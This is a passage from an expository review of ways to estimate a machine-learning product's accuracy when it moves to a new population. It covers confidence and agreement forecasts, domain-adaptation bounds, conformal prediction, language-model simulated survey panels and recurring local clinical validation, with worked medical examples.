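1. Run the model on labelled source cases that it hasn't seen and count the correct answers, say 920 out of 1,000.
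2. Find the confidence level that 920 of those 1,000 answers exceed, say 0.70.
3. Run the model on unlabelled target cases. If 4,100 of 5,000 answers exceed 0.70, the forecast is 82 percent accuracy.

The method sets the cut-off so that, in the source population, the number of answers above it equals the number of right answers. Some answers above the cut-off are still wrong, and some below it are right. The estimate for the target population rests on the assumption that the same cut-off will make the two totals match there too.

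Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text models, mostly under distortions such as blur and under changes in where the data came from. The forecast's average error was between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points on most data sets. Errors were much larger when the target contained new subtypes of a familiar category, as when a model learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. In four such tests, the best version of the method was off by an average of 6.6, 10.6, 11.4 and 18.3 points. New subtypes are the closest match in these experiments to a disease missing from an app's training data.

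*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that confidence-based forecasts tended to underestimate the error rate after a shift. Radar is very different from medicine, but the finding fits what researchers know about overconfident networks. A company deciding on a release should worry most about underestimating the error rate.

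Accuracy may also be the wrong measure to estimate. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can be nearly 100 percent accurate on a rare disease by labelling everyone healthy, and that models tend to be too confident about common classes and not confident enough about rare ones. A single correction for all classes leaves both errors in place, so they fitted a separate correction for each predicted class.

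They tested the idea on everyday photographs and on a skin-lesion model trained on one collection of images and applied to images from seven other institutions. Averaged over these tasks and several estimation methods, the separate corrections cut the error in forecast accuracy from 6.6 to 5.8 points, and the best of these methods reduced it to 2.9. The error in forecast sensitivity fell from 20.4 to 15.0 points, which is still large for a doctor who wants to know how many cancers a product will miss. When the target images came only from the two rarest of ten classes, accuracy forecasts were off by 21.7 points even with the separate corrections.

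*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes such failures to basing the forecast on the model under test, whose biases grow when the data shift. It blends the product's answers with those of a foundation model, a large model with much broader training, and measures how closely the product's answers match the blend. This improved forecasts across a range of data sets. It probably helps least where the foundation model also lacks data on the target population.

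### Agreement between models

Another approach measures how often pairs of models give the same answer, which developers can do without labels. As the previous section described, the accuracies of different models in two populations often fall on a line. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted the agreement of pairs of neural networks in the same way. They found that whenever the accuracies fell close to a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines were nearly the same. Developers can therefore use agreement to estimate the missing accuracy figures.

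To make a forecast, the developer runs at least three networks on both populations and records how often each pair agrees. The developer converts every percentage with the probit function, which turns a share into the matching point on a bell curve (50 percent becomes 0 and 92 percent becomes about 1.41), and fits a line to the converted agreement rates. If the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −0.3, a model with 92 percent accuracy in the source population has a forecast of 0.8 × 1.41 − 0.3 = 0.83, which converts back to about 80 percent. Baek and colleagues also describe a slightly more accurate version that uses each model's own agreement figures.

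That version's estimates were off by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight data sets where the plotted results fell along a line, and by 3.9 on the eighth. Its errors were larger, about 5 percentage points, on wildlife photographs and on tissue images from different hospitals, where the plotted results were scattered. Average Thresholded Confidence was off by about 12 percentage points on both. A company with only one model can use copies saved at different stages of its training, though the estimates are then a little less accurate.

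This method's great advantage over confidence-based ones is a built-in check that needs no labels. If the agreements don't fall on a line, the developer knows not to rely on the forecast. But Baek and colleagues found the pattern by experiment and have no general proof of it, and it doesn't hold for simpler models such as logistic regression. Models with similar training data can also make the same mistake. If every network has learned that a scaly red patch is eczema, they may all predict eczema when the patient has a fungal infection.

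All these methods fail under concept shift. In the hate-speech study described earlier, people in five countries often disagreed about the same posts, but a forecast based only on the posts has to be the same for all five.

Forecasts are still useful if a company trusts low ones more than high ones. A forecast of 60 percent accuracy is enough reason to hold back a diagnostic product, and a company can compare forecasts across clinics to decide where to pay for diagnoses first. A forecast of 90 percent is weaker evidence that the product is ready, because the failures described here can easily produce a high forecast for a poor product.

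### Adjusting a cancer score without local tests

Estimation has also produced a practical tool in breast cancer care. Oncotype DX, a test of 21 genes in a tumour, helps doctors decide whether a patient with a common type of early breast cancer needs chemotherapy. It costs about 4,000 dollars, and only about 5 percent of eligible patients in India get it. In *Deep Learning on Histopathological Images to Predict Breast Cancer Recurrence Risk*, Shamai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on patients from a large clinical trial to estimate the test's score from ordinary microscope slides and basic clinical information.

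At other hospitals the model's scores tended to be too high on average, although the true scores had a similar distribution everywhere. The usual remedy is recalibration against local test results, but the hospitals that would benefit most from the model don't have any. Shamai and colleagues replaced them with an estimate:

1. Collect slides and clinical details from about 100 local patients.
2. Predict each patient's genomic score with a simpler model that uses only age, tumour size, tumour grade and two hormone receptor results, and average the predictions.
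3. Run the full model on the same patients and average its scores.
4. Divide the first average by the second to get a scaling factor.
5. Multiply every future patient's score by that factor.

If the simple model's average is 18 and the full model's is 22.5, the factor is 0.8. A patient's score of 30 then becomes 24, which is below the high-risk cut-off of 26.

Shamai and colleagues could check the results at three Israeli hospitals and one in Chicago because patients there had taken the genomic test. AUC for finding high-risk tumours was between 0.858 and 0.903. The scaling did not affect these figures, since it leaves the ranking unchanged. It is meant to make the cut-offs work, and they performed similarly at all four hospitals. Between 95 and 99 percent of the high-risk patients scored above the lower cut-off of 16, so few of them would have been wrongly ruled out as high-risk. Of the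 patients above the upper cut-off, 63 to 69 percent were high-risk.

This is better evidence than most forecasting methods have, because the researchers made the adjustment without local genomic results and then checked it against those results. It is less convincing for the countries that need the tool most, because the four hospitals had similar true scores and, as Shamai and colleagues acknowledge, patients from low-income countries are underrepresented in their data. The simple model also comes from the original trial and must itself work in the new population. If pathologists in a new country grade tumours more severely, the estimated average could be, say, 10 percent too high. Every score would then also be 10 percent too high, so a patient who should have scored 24 would score 26.4 and be placed in the high-risk group.

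### Simulated users

A company without local answers could also ask a language model to make them up by playing the local people. Market researchers already do this with simulated panels of consumers. Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, set out rules for when such a panel can stand in for real people. A panel can be wrong, they argue, because it contains the wrong mix of people or because the simulated people answer differently from real people like them. These are covariate shift and concept shift, and the total error is the sum of the two:

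real average − simulated average = Σ (q − p) × real answer + Σ p × (real answer − simulated answer)

The sums run over groups of people, where p is a group's share of the panel and q is its share of the real customers. Suppose the panel is 80 percent young and the customers are 30 percent young. Among customers, 50 percent of the young and 20 percent of the old would buy a product, but the language model predicts 60 and 30 percent. The panel's overall estimate is then 54 percent, but the true figure is 29 percent. The wrong mix accounts for 15 points of the error and the wrong answers for the other 10. Reweighting the panel to match the customers removes only the 15 points due to the mix.

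Tigre and Souto propose three checks, starting with the cheapest:

- **Overlap.** The company reweights the panel to match its customers and calculates the effective sample size. More than 10 percent of the panel is adequate, and less than 1 percent is a reason to abandon it.
- **Stability.** Several language models simulate the same people. If their rankings of customer groups have a correlation below 0.5, the company should also abandon the panel.
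- **Calibration.** The company surveys some real customers and measures, within each group, how much real answers rise when simulated answers rise. A slope of 1 is ideal and 0.5 to 1.5 is acceptable. A negative slope in one group when the overall slope is positive rules out the panel for that group.

The first two checks need no survey, but they can only rule a panel out. Tigre and Souto require some answers from real people before anyone relies on a panel, which conflicts with the hope that simulation could replace local data altogether. They describe their thresholds as working defaults, which their experiments don't validate.

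They applied the checks to a 2016 American election survey in which 2,286 people had rated the political parties from 0 to 100. The simulated respondents had the same demographic profiles as the real ones, so overlap was nearly perfect. Three language models also ranked Democrats, independents and Republicans in the same order by warmth towards the Democratic Party. But real Democrats gave their party an average of 73, while the models' figures were 90, 84 and 55. In this case, agreement between the models on the ranking did not mean their ratings were accurate, and agreement was easy to reach with only three groups to rank.

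A second data set paired 2,058 Americans with individual "digital twins", each a language model supplied with one person's earlier answers. Asked whether people would buy 40 grocery products at given prices, the twins predicted a purchase rate of 43.1 percent, close to the real rate of 44.1. Calibration slopes were between 0.80 and 0.93 across groups. When Tigre and Souto took people with incomes of at least 75,000 dollars as the target, the slopes fell to between 0.21 and 0.28, so a company that trusted the overall result could have misjudged its richer customers. The twins were also poor at reproducing human reasoning errors. The correlation between twins and people was 0.86 for the grocery questions but only about 0.39 for a well-known puzzle in which many people judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one. The language models in these tests are now several generations old, and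 newer ones may imitate people better. Tigre and Souto would still want a new check, because a result for one model and one type of question doesn't carry over to another.

If a panel is useful but biased, a company can sometimes correct it. It needs a list of everyone it invited to a real survey, a record of who replied, and a simulated answer for each person on the list. The corrected average is the mean, over everyone invited, of

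simulated answer + (R / π) × (real answer − simulated answer)

where R is 1 for people who replied and 0 for everyone else, and π is the estimated chance that a person like this would reply. Someone with a one in four chance of replying therefore has their correction counted four times, to stand in for three similar people who stayed silent. In practice, Tigre and Souto first use the survey replies to improve the predictions.

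The method assumes that people who reply and people who don't would give similar answers once the company has accounted for everything on its list. To test this, Tigre and Souto hid some of the real answers in both data sets. When the chance of hiding an answer depended only on recorded traits, the corrected averages were almost exactly right. When that chance depended on the answer itself, the corrected party ratings were off by 5.3 to 5.7 points out of 100, and intervals that should have contained the true value 95 percent of the time did so in less than 1 percent of trials.

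## The view that the worst case can be bounded in advance

Supporters of bounds would rather know how high the error rate could be than have a forecast of it, because a forecast can be wrong in either direction and many are too optimistic when populations differ most. If a company can accept errors in 20 percent of cases and can show that the rate won't exceed 18 percent, it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 6 or 16. But every bound, like a forecast, depends on an assumption about how the two populations differ.

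### Source error, divergence and joint error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved the best-known bound in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). It applies to models that give yes-or-no answers:

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

A further margin allows for sampling error and shrinks as the samples grow.

**Source error** is how often the product is wrong in the source population, which the developer can measure.

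**Divergence**, d, measures the difference between the two populations using the family of models that the product belongs to, such as all linear models with the same inputs. For any two models in the family, the developer can measure how often they disagree in each population without labels. Half of d is the largest change in that rate between the populations, over all pairs of models. If one pair disagrees on 4 percent of source cases and 12 percent of target cases, and no other pair changes more, half of d is 8 percentage points.

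**Joint error**, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error rates that any single model in the family achieves. If the model with the smallest sum errs on 2 percent of source cases and 3 percent of target cases, λ is 5 percentage points.

A product with a source error of 5 percent then has a target error of at most 5 + 8 + 5 = 18 percent. The proof compares the product with the best joint model. When the two give different answers, at least one is wrong, so they disagree on at most 5 + 2 = 7 percent of source cases. Moving to the target population adds at most 8 points, so they disagree on at most 15 percent of target cases. The product can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint model or where the joint model is wrong, so its target error is at most 15 + 3 = 18 percent.

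The developer can't calculate λ without labels from the target population, because λ includes an error rate on that population. Ben-David and colleagues point out that a developer with enough labels to estimate λ would hardly need the source data. In their own experiments, which classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, they treated λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware.

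The hate-speech labels described earlier are a case where λ is large. Suppose the same posts circulate in Singapore and South Africa, and a filter matches Singapore's labels perfectly. Its source error is zero, and so is the divergence, because the posts are the same. But the two countries' labels differ on 26 percent of the posts, and a filter that isn't given the country must be wrong about each of those posts in one country or the other. So λ is 26 points, and the bound equals the filter's actual error rate in South Africa. But the developer could not have calculated λ without South African labels.

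The divergence is also hard to measure. Finding the worst pair of models usually takes too much computation, so Ben-David and colleagues trained a classifier to tell reviews of one product type from reviews of another and used its success as a measure of distance. This shortcut can underestimate the divergence, but a valid bound needs a figure at least as large as the true one. Even so, the distance between book or DVD reviews and clothing reviews was well above 50 percent, which alone put the bound above the error rate of random guessing. The distances were more useful for ranking product types, since models trained on more distant ones made more errors on clothing reviews.

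A developer can shrink the divergence by transforming the inputs until the model receives similar ones from both populations, but this may raise the joint error. If every clue to the country were removed from a driving system's inputs, the system would receive similar inputs in America and China, but no single rule about bus lanes would be right in both. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) derives a minimum joint error for such methods. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) warns that reducing the divergence may not be enough when no model does well in both populations.

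Newer bounds, including the one in *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), still contain λ. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) removes much of the rest of the bound. Its method looks for a model whose rate of disagreement with each candidate model on target inputs is at most that candidate's error rate in the source population, plus a small margin. In the example above, such a model would disagree with the reference on at most 2 percent of target cases, so its target error would be at most 2 + 3 = 5 percent plus the margin, instead of 18 percent. The developer can check the disagreement condition without target labels, but still needs them to estimate λ, which is the remaining 5 percent.

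### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examined three assumptions that might let a model learn from one population and work in another. The assumptions are that the two populations have similar inputs, that one model in the family does well in both, and that the same input has the same right answer in both. They proved that learning can fail when the inputs aren't similar, even if the other two assumptions hold. It can also fail when no model does well in both populations, even if the other two hold. These results apply to every algorithm that has no labelled data from the second population.

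A simple case shows why dissimilar inputs are a problem. Suppose a skin app learned only from patients under 60 and the target patients are all older. A certain mark might be harmless at any age, or it might be harmless up to 60 and dangerous afterwards. Both rules fit the source data perfectly, and photographs of older patients are compatible with both if they come without diagnoses. Whichever rule is true would give the right answer for every patient in both populations, and the right answer for each input would not have changed, but no algorithm can determine from these data which rule that is.

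Ben David and colleagues also showed that reweighting the training data can greatly improve a model in one situation and badly damage it in another, although the developer's data look the same in both.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even very strong assumptions don't always make the problem manageable, because the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. But they also found that in some settings most of those cases can be unlabelled ones from the target population, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

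### The worst-off fifth of users

Under the broad-data view, a developer has to decide which groups to test, and there are too many combinations of traits to test them all. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) presents a method that doesn't require a list of groups. The developer chooses which traits matter, such as age, region or diagnosis, and a minimum share of the source population, such as 20 percent. The method then estimates the highest average error in any subpopulation of at least that size defined by those traits.

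Suppose that a product has these expected error rates.

| Kind of user | Share of source population | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5% | 30% |
| Medium | 15% | 10% |
| Easy | 80% | 2% |

The average error is 0.05 × 30 + 0.15 × 10 + 0.80 × 2 = 4.6 percent. The worst fifth consists of all the hard and medium users, whose average error is (5 × 30 + 15 × 10) / 20 = 15 percent.

That 15 percent is also an upper bound on the error rate in a new population if two conditions hold. First, no kind of user can be more than five times as common there as in the source population, because five is one divided by 20 percent. Second, the same input must keep the same right answer, so that each kind of user has the same expected error as before. The worst population that meets both conditions has 25 percent hard users and 75 percent medium users, and its error rate is exactly 15 percent. If half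 the users were hard and half medium, hard users would be ten times as common as in the source population, and the error rate would be 20 percent.

If the traits, such as age and region, cover only part of the model's input, the bound also requires people of the same age and region to be alike in both populations.

The skin-diagnosis app in Uganda would have exceeded the five-times limit, because Black skin was roughly 10 to 20 times as common in the Ugandan images as in the app's training data. The developer would have had to look at the worst 5 or 10 percent of the source population instead of the worst 20 percent. A smaller share gives a higher bound, which is also less precise because it rests on fewer test cases.

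A developer can also start from the highest acceptable error and work backwards. If the limit is 10 percent, the product in the table meets it for every subpopulation that makes up at least 32.5 percent of the source population. The company could release it wherever no kind of user is more than about three times as common as in the source population. Li and colleagues call the threshold share, here 32.5 percent, a certificate of robustness.

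In practice, the developer sees only whether the product was right about each person, not that person's expected error. Li and colleagues therefore estimate it:

1. On part of the labelled source data, train a second model to predict the product's error from the chosen traits.
2. On the remaining data, rank people by predicted error and average the predictions for the worst fifth.
3. Correct that average by comparing the predictions with the product's actual errors on those people.
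4. Repeat with the parts of the data swapped, and average the results.

One study applied this approach to models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients. The simplest model did about as well as three others, even on the 5 percent of patients for whom predictions were worst. But for those patients, every model's prediction loss was far above its average, up to six times as high.

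They also compared four models that identify land use in satellite images. All four were about 60 percent accurate on images taken up to 2013. A model based on CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned images, scored best on the worst-case measure, while a different model had the best average loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP-based model was 56 percent accurate and the others 51 to 53 percent. In Africa, the region with the worst results, it was 38 percent accurate and the others 31 to 33 percent. The worst-case measure was useful for identifying the best of the four models without the later images, but a company that released that model in Africa would still have had a poor product.

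The worst-case result depends as much on the choice of traits as on the choice of share. Li and colleagues found much worse worst-case results when they added the correct land-use category to the traits, which made the measure also cover changes in how common each category was. A medical developer who wants protection against label shift would likewise have to include the diagnosis among the traits.

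### A critic trained to disagree

The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound depends on the worst pair of models in a whole family, but a company only wants to know about its own product. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore keep the product fixed and look for one opponent:

1. Train a second model, the critic, to agree with the product on source cases and disagree with it on target cases.
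2. On fresh cases, subtract their rate of disagreement in the source population from their rate in the target population.
3. Add the difference to the product's source error, along with a margin for sampling error.

Suppose the product errs on 8 percent of source cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of source cases and 20 percent of target cases. The bound is 8 + (20 − 3) = 25 percent before adding the margin. With 5,000 cases from each population and 99 percent confidence, the margin is 4.8 points, which brings the bound to about 30 percent.

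If the critic's answers were the true ones, the difference in step 2 would equal the performance gap. The bound therefore holds if the critic's answers make the product look at least as bad as the true answers do. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is likely, because the developer trains the critic to make the product fail, while nobody chose the true answers for that purpose. The critic has to be fairly simple, because an unrestricted one could agree with the product on every source case and disagree on every target case, making the bound useless.

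Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of images, including satellite pictures and tumour tissue from different hospitals. The table compares it with Average Thresholded Confidence, the forecasting method described earlier, for models trained in the usual ways. A critic that uses the product's output scores has less information than one that uses its internal features, so it disagrees with the product less.

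| Method | Average distance from true error | True error no higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Average Thresholded Confidence | 6.7 points | 30% of cases |
| Critic using output scores | 15.0 points | 99% of cases |
| Same, without the sampling margin | 8.3 points | 76% of cases |
| Critic using internal features | 28.1 points | 100% of cases |

For a company worried about an unexpectedly bad product, 99 percent is a large advantage over 30 percent, but the bound is typically about 15 points too high.

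The method is less reliable for products the developer trained to make the two populations look alike. This training also removes the differences a critic could use, so the critic rarely disagrees with the product even when the product performs badly. For these products, the bound from output scores held in only 75 percent of cases.

The bound can also be too low because developers have trained too weak a critic. A computer can't easily maximise disagreement directly, so it maximises a smoother substitute. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) reports that existing substitutes don't necessarily produce the most damaging critic, even with unlimited data.

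The bound also assumes that the right answers are the same in both populations. In the hate-speech example, the posts are identical in the two countries, so every critic disagrees with the filter equally often in both. The bound would be zero plus the sampling margin, but the true error is 26 percent. *ODD* (2025), which refines the method by accounting for where the populations overlap, gives a more general formula with an extra term for differences in the right answers. Calculating that term, again called λ, requires labels from the target population.

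### Sets of answers instead of single answers

Some methods put a limit on a different kind of error. A product can give a set of possible answers, such as "eczema or fungal infection", and the developer can try to guarantee that the set contains the right one at least 90 percent of the time. That percentage is the coverage. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the 1990s, builds such sets from almost any model:

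1. Take 999 labelled cases that the model hasn't seen.
2. Give each a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the cut-off, say 0.85.
4. For a new patient, include every answer that scores 0.85 or less, which here means every answer with a probability of at least 15 percent.

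If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 999, their score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 900. This holds however bad the model is, because the sets are longer when the model is worse.

The guarantee can fail in a new population because coverage, like an error rate, is an average over groups. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage falls when groups that are harder for the model become more common.

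In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restored the guarantee under covariate shift by reweighting the scores before choosing the cut-off. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a target coverage of 90 percent. Ordinary sets covered 90.2 percent of cases without a shift and 82.2 percent after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Weighted sets covered 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated ones. Coverage varied more from trial to trial with weighting, because the weights reduced the effective sample size.

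Tibshirani and colleagues suggest a use that would suit hospitals with private data. Suppose 20 percent of the patients at hospital A have a sensitive trait, and hospital B reveals only that 60 percent of its patients have it. Hospital A can build valid sets for hospital B by giving its own patients with the trait a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 0.5. This works if patients with the trait are otherwise alike at both hospitals, and patients without it are too.

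Weighted sets need the same overlap between the populations as other kinds of reweighting, as *KMM-CP* (2026) notes.

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, don't assume covariate shift. The developer instead chooses a maximum distance between the populations, and the sets keep their coverage for every shift within it, including changes in the right answers. One version of the distance, ρ, is the average over source cases of (w − 1)², where w is how many times as common a case is in the target population. If the sets cover a share β of source cases, their coverage in any population within that distance is at least

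β − √(ρβ(1 − β))

In the earlier reweighting example, the population went from 80 percent young to 30 percent young. The weights were 0.375 and 3.5, which makes ρ about 1.56. Sets with 90 percent coverage in the source population are guaranteed to cover at least 52.5 percent of cases in the target population. To guarantee 90 percent there, the developer would need sets that cover about 99.4 percent of source cases, and these could be much larger.

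Cauchois and colleagues tested smaller shifts, using new versions of well-known image collections, which other researchers had built by following the original procedures. Ordinary sets covered 88 percent of cases instead of 95 in one collection and 80 percent instead of 90 in another. Robust sets covered more and weren't much longer. To choose the distance, Cauchois and colleagues searched the source data for large subsets with poor coverage and made the sets long enough for those subsets. This is reasonable, but a new country may differ in ways that no subset of the source data does. They regard the right amount of robustness as the most glaring open question.

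### Prediction sets in real hospitals

Tests on real patients have been less encouraging. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) moved models for chronic kidney disease from one public data set to the records of another patient population. Coverage in the new population was between 22 and 25 percent, against a target of 90 percent. Two of the models gave a single answer for almost every patient, which would normally be a sign of confidence, but about three quarters of those answers were wrong.

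The paper recommends coverage as a warning signal, since an operator who sees it fall from 97 to 22 percent knows that something is wrong. But the operator can't calculate coverage without knowing which patients have the disease, so the signal can't replace local diagnoses before release, though it is valuable once they arrive.

Average coverage can also hide failures at individual hospitals. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) examined intensive-care records from many American hospitals. Prediction sets can cover enough patients on average but too few of those with, for example, no recorded urine output, so the researchers adjusted the sets for groups with different missing data. Coverage improved for those groups overall, but unevenly across hospitals. In the pooled results, excess coverage at one hospital could cancel a shortfall at another.

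*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found that coverage also failed when the researchers changed only how common each diagnosis was. If a clinic knows its disease rates from past records, the developer can reweight the labelled cases to match them. Otherwise, the paper suggests collecting new labelled cases in each place, which amounts to recalibrating locally.

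Changes over time have had similar effects. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) used business records from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage ranged from 84 to 100 percent on the earlier data and from 12 to 100 percent on the later data. Adjusting the prediction sets as results came in restored the average coverage but made the sets much less informative.

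### Too loose or too trusting

Critics say that bounds are either too loose to use or too dependent on assumptions nobody can check. The disagreement bound from internal features never failed in Rosenfeld and Garg's main tests, but it was 28 percentage points too high on average. A product with a true error rate of 10 percent could easily get a bound of 38 percent. A company that relied on such bounds would hold back many good products from people who could have benefited from them. Tighter bounds require stronger assumptions, and the hate-speech example shows how badly they can fail when those assumptions are false.

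Supporters reply that every method needs assumptions and that a bound at least makes them explicit. The company can then see which one its release decision depends on. In the example with a bound of 18 percent, source error and divergence account for 13 points, and the other 5 are the assumed value of λ. If the company accepts errors up to 20 percent, λ can be as high as 7 points. The company could check this by asking doctors in both countries to diagnose the same few hundred photographs. If doctors from different countries disagree much more often than doctors from the same country, λ is probably too high, and the company shouldn't rely on the bound.

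The worst-case subpopulation method makes part of this check easier, since public statistics may be enough to show whether any recorded kind of user is more than five times as common in the new country. Those statistics can't show whether the right answers are the same in both countries.

This is a good defence of using bounds to decide what to investigate, but a weaker defence of releasing a product on a bound alone, because the most doubtful assumption usually concerns the right answers, and checking it takes local labels. A company with those labels can also measure the error rate directly. With 300 labelled cases and an error rate of 10 percent, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, much less than the 15 points by which the tighter disagreement bound typically overshoots.

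## The view that every new population needs its own test

Supporters of local testing think a company should count the product's errors in every new population before anyone there relies on it. They don't expect the result to apply to the next population, and they expect it to go out of date.

### The case against universal models

Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) make the argument with an invented example in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*. Hospital A, a large specialist centre, builds a system that predicts which patients will catch a contagious diarrhoeal infection. A study there finds that the system helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B, a rural partner, adopts it and gets poor results, because the system learned its rules under hospital A's programme to control antibiotic use and hospital B has no such programme. The same patient record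 can therefore mean a different risk of infection at each hospital, a difference called concept shift.

Futoma and colleagues see no reason for hospital A to give up a system that works there. Hospital B can copy hospital A's methods for preparing data, training and testing, and apply them to its own patients.

Futoma and colleagues also argue that local details are often what makes a model accurate. Many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment, so a model that predicts these deaths largely learns when doctors and families make that decision. In one well-known set of records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because they got more intensive care. A model trained on such records would predict a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, which is accurate where they get this extra care but dangerous elsewhere. Removing everything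 that depends on local practice would make the model less accurate at the hospital where it was developed. Futoma and colleagues think the demand for universal models often produces systems that are mediocre or poor in many hospitals instead of good in one. They accept that one model might work everywhere when the signal is strong and sites differ little, and they give eye photographs as a possible case.

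The usual safeguard in medicine is external validation, which means testing a finished model on data from a place or group not used to build it. Van Calster and colleagues consider one such test a snapshot. They cite a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in hospital, which researchers checked on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, the AUC was 0.77 and there were 65 deaths for every 100 the model predicted, but the results varied widely. The 95 percent prediction interval, the range where a new hospital's result should fall 19 times out of 20, was 0.63 to 0.87 for the AUC and 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths. A hospital that adopted the model without testing it could therefore have had less than a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many.

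Some models perform much more consistently across populations. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a study of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer at 17 centres in seven countries. About 26 percent of the tumours were malignant at specialist cancer centres and 10 percent at the other centres, yet AUCs were 0.90 to 0.95 at the specialist centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. If a model has done well in dozens of varied places, one more test is unlikely to change anyone's mind, although Van Calster and colleagues say even this record would be no guarantee. Few models have such a record. Si, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *From bedside to bench*, put the number of new clinical prediction models at about 10,000 a year and say that external validation remains relatively rare.

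In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) propose a new standard: testing a model at each site before use and at intervals afterwards. They say researchers often pick outside data sets because they are available, not because they resemble the patients on whom hospitals will use the model. They would ask how a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, given how much the patients and their care differ.

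Their main example is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the American hospital software company Epic. *All models are local* (2023), a longer version of the argument, recounts that Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 from three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. Epic then announced that it would fit the next version to each hospital's own patients.

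### How a local test works

A full local test has these steps:

1. Run the product on past local cases, if there are usable records, and then silently on new ones. In a silent run the product scores every patient, but staff don't see the scores.
2. Find out the right answer for each case by a method that doesn't depend on the score.
3. Measure discrimination and calibration for everyone, and then for each group with enough cases.
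4. Choose a cut-off that suits local disease rates and resources.
5. Recalibrate the scores if they are too high or too low, and check the corrected scores on cases that played no part in the correction.
6. Decide whether to release the product, retrain it or reject it.

The run has to be silent because acting on a warning can destroy the evidence that it was right. If a doctor sees a high risk score and treats the patient early, the patient may recover, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues raise this as a problem for any model already in use, because nobody observes what would have happened without it. But during a silent run, patients go without warnings that might have helped them, and nobody learns how staff will respond to the alarms. Youssef and colleagues would also use the data from the silent run to adjust the model, and they think even a small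 amount, collected over a short period, can be valuable.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Suppose a product flags 100 of 1,000 people, and laboratory tests find the disease in 15 of them. If the clinic tests nobody else, it can't tell whether the product missed one case or thirty. If it also tests a random 300 of the other 900 and finds two cases, it can estimate that the product missed about six in all. Sensitivity is then about 15 out of 21, or 71 percent, but this estimate is very rough because it depends on just two missed cases.

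The number of sick people usually decides how large the test must be. To measure a sensitivity s to within a margin m, the clinic needs about

people with the disease = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / m²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 percentage points takes 138 people with the disease. A clinic where 20 percent of patients have it would need to test about 690 people, and a screening programme where 2 percent have it about 6,900. A separate estimate for women, or for people with HIV, takes another 138 cases in that group. Van Calster and colleagues give a similar rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of whichever outcome is less common.

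### Recalibration

Recalibration works on log-odds. A risk p has odds of p / (1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds is 0 for a risk of 50 percent, 2.20 for 90 percent and −2.20 for 10 percent. The standard correction is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The hospital estimates a and b by logistic regression, choosing the values that make its own patients' outcomes most probable. Changing a moves every risk up or down. A value of b below 1 pulls extreme risks towards the middle, and a value above 1 spreads them out. For the COVID-19 model, b averaged 0.50, so its log-odds were about twice as spread out as they should have been.

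Suppose that a hospital's data give a = −1 and b = 0.8.

| Old risk | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.76 | 6% |
| 50% | 0 | −1.00 | 27% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.76 | 68% |

If doctors treat everyone with a risk above 30 percent, the patient in the second row no longer qualifies.

Under pure label shift, b is 1 and only a has to change. In the earlier example of moving from a clinic to a screening programme, a is about −2.5.

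As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order, so it can't fix a model that ranks them badly. If the scores are no better than chance in the new population, the best value of b is about zero, and the formula gives every patient the local average risk. Those risks would be well calibrated but wouldn't help tell patients apart.

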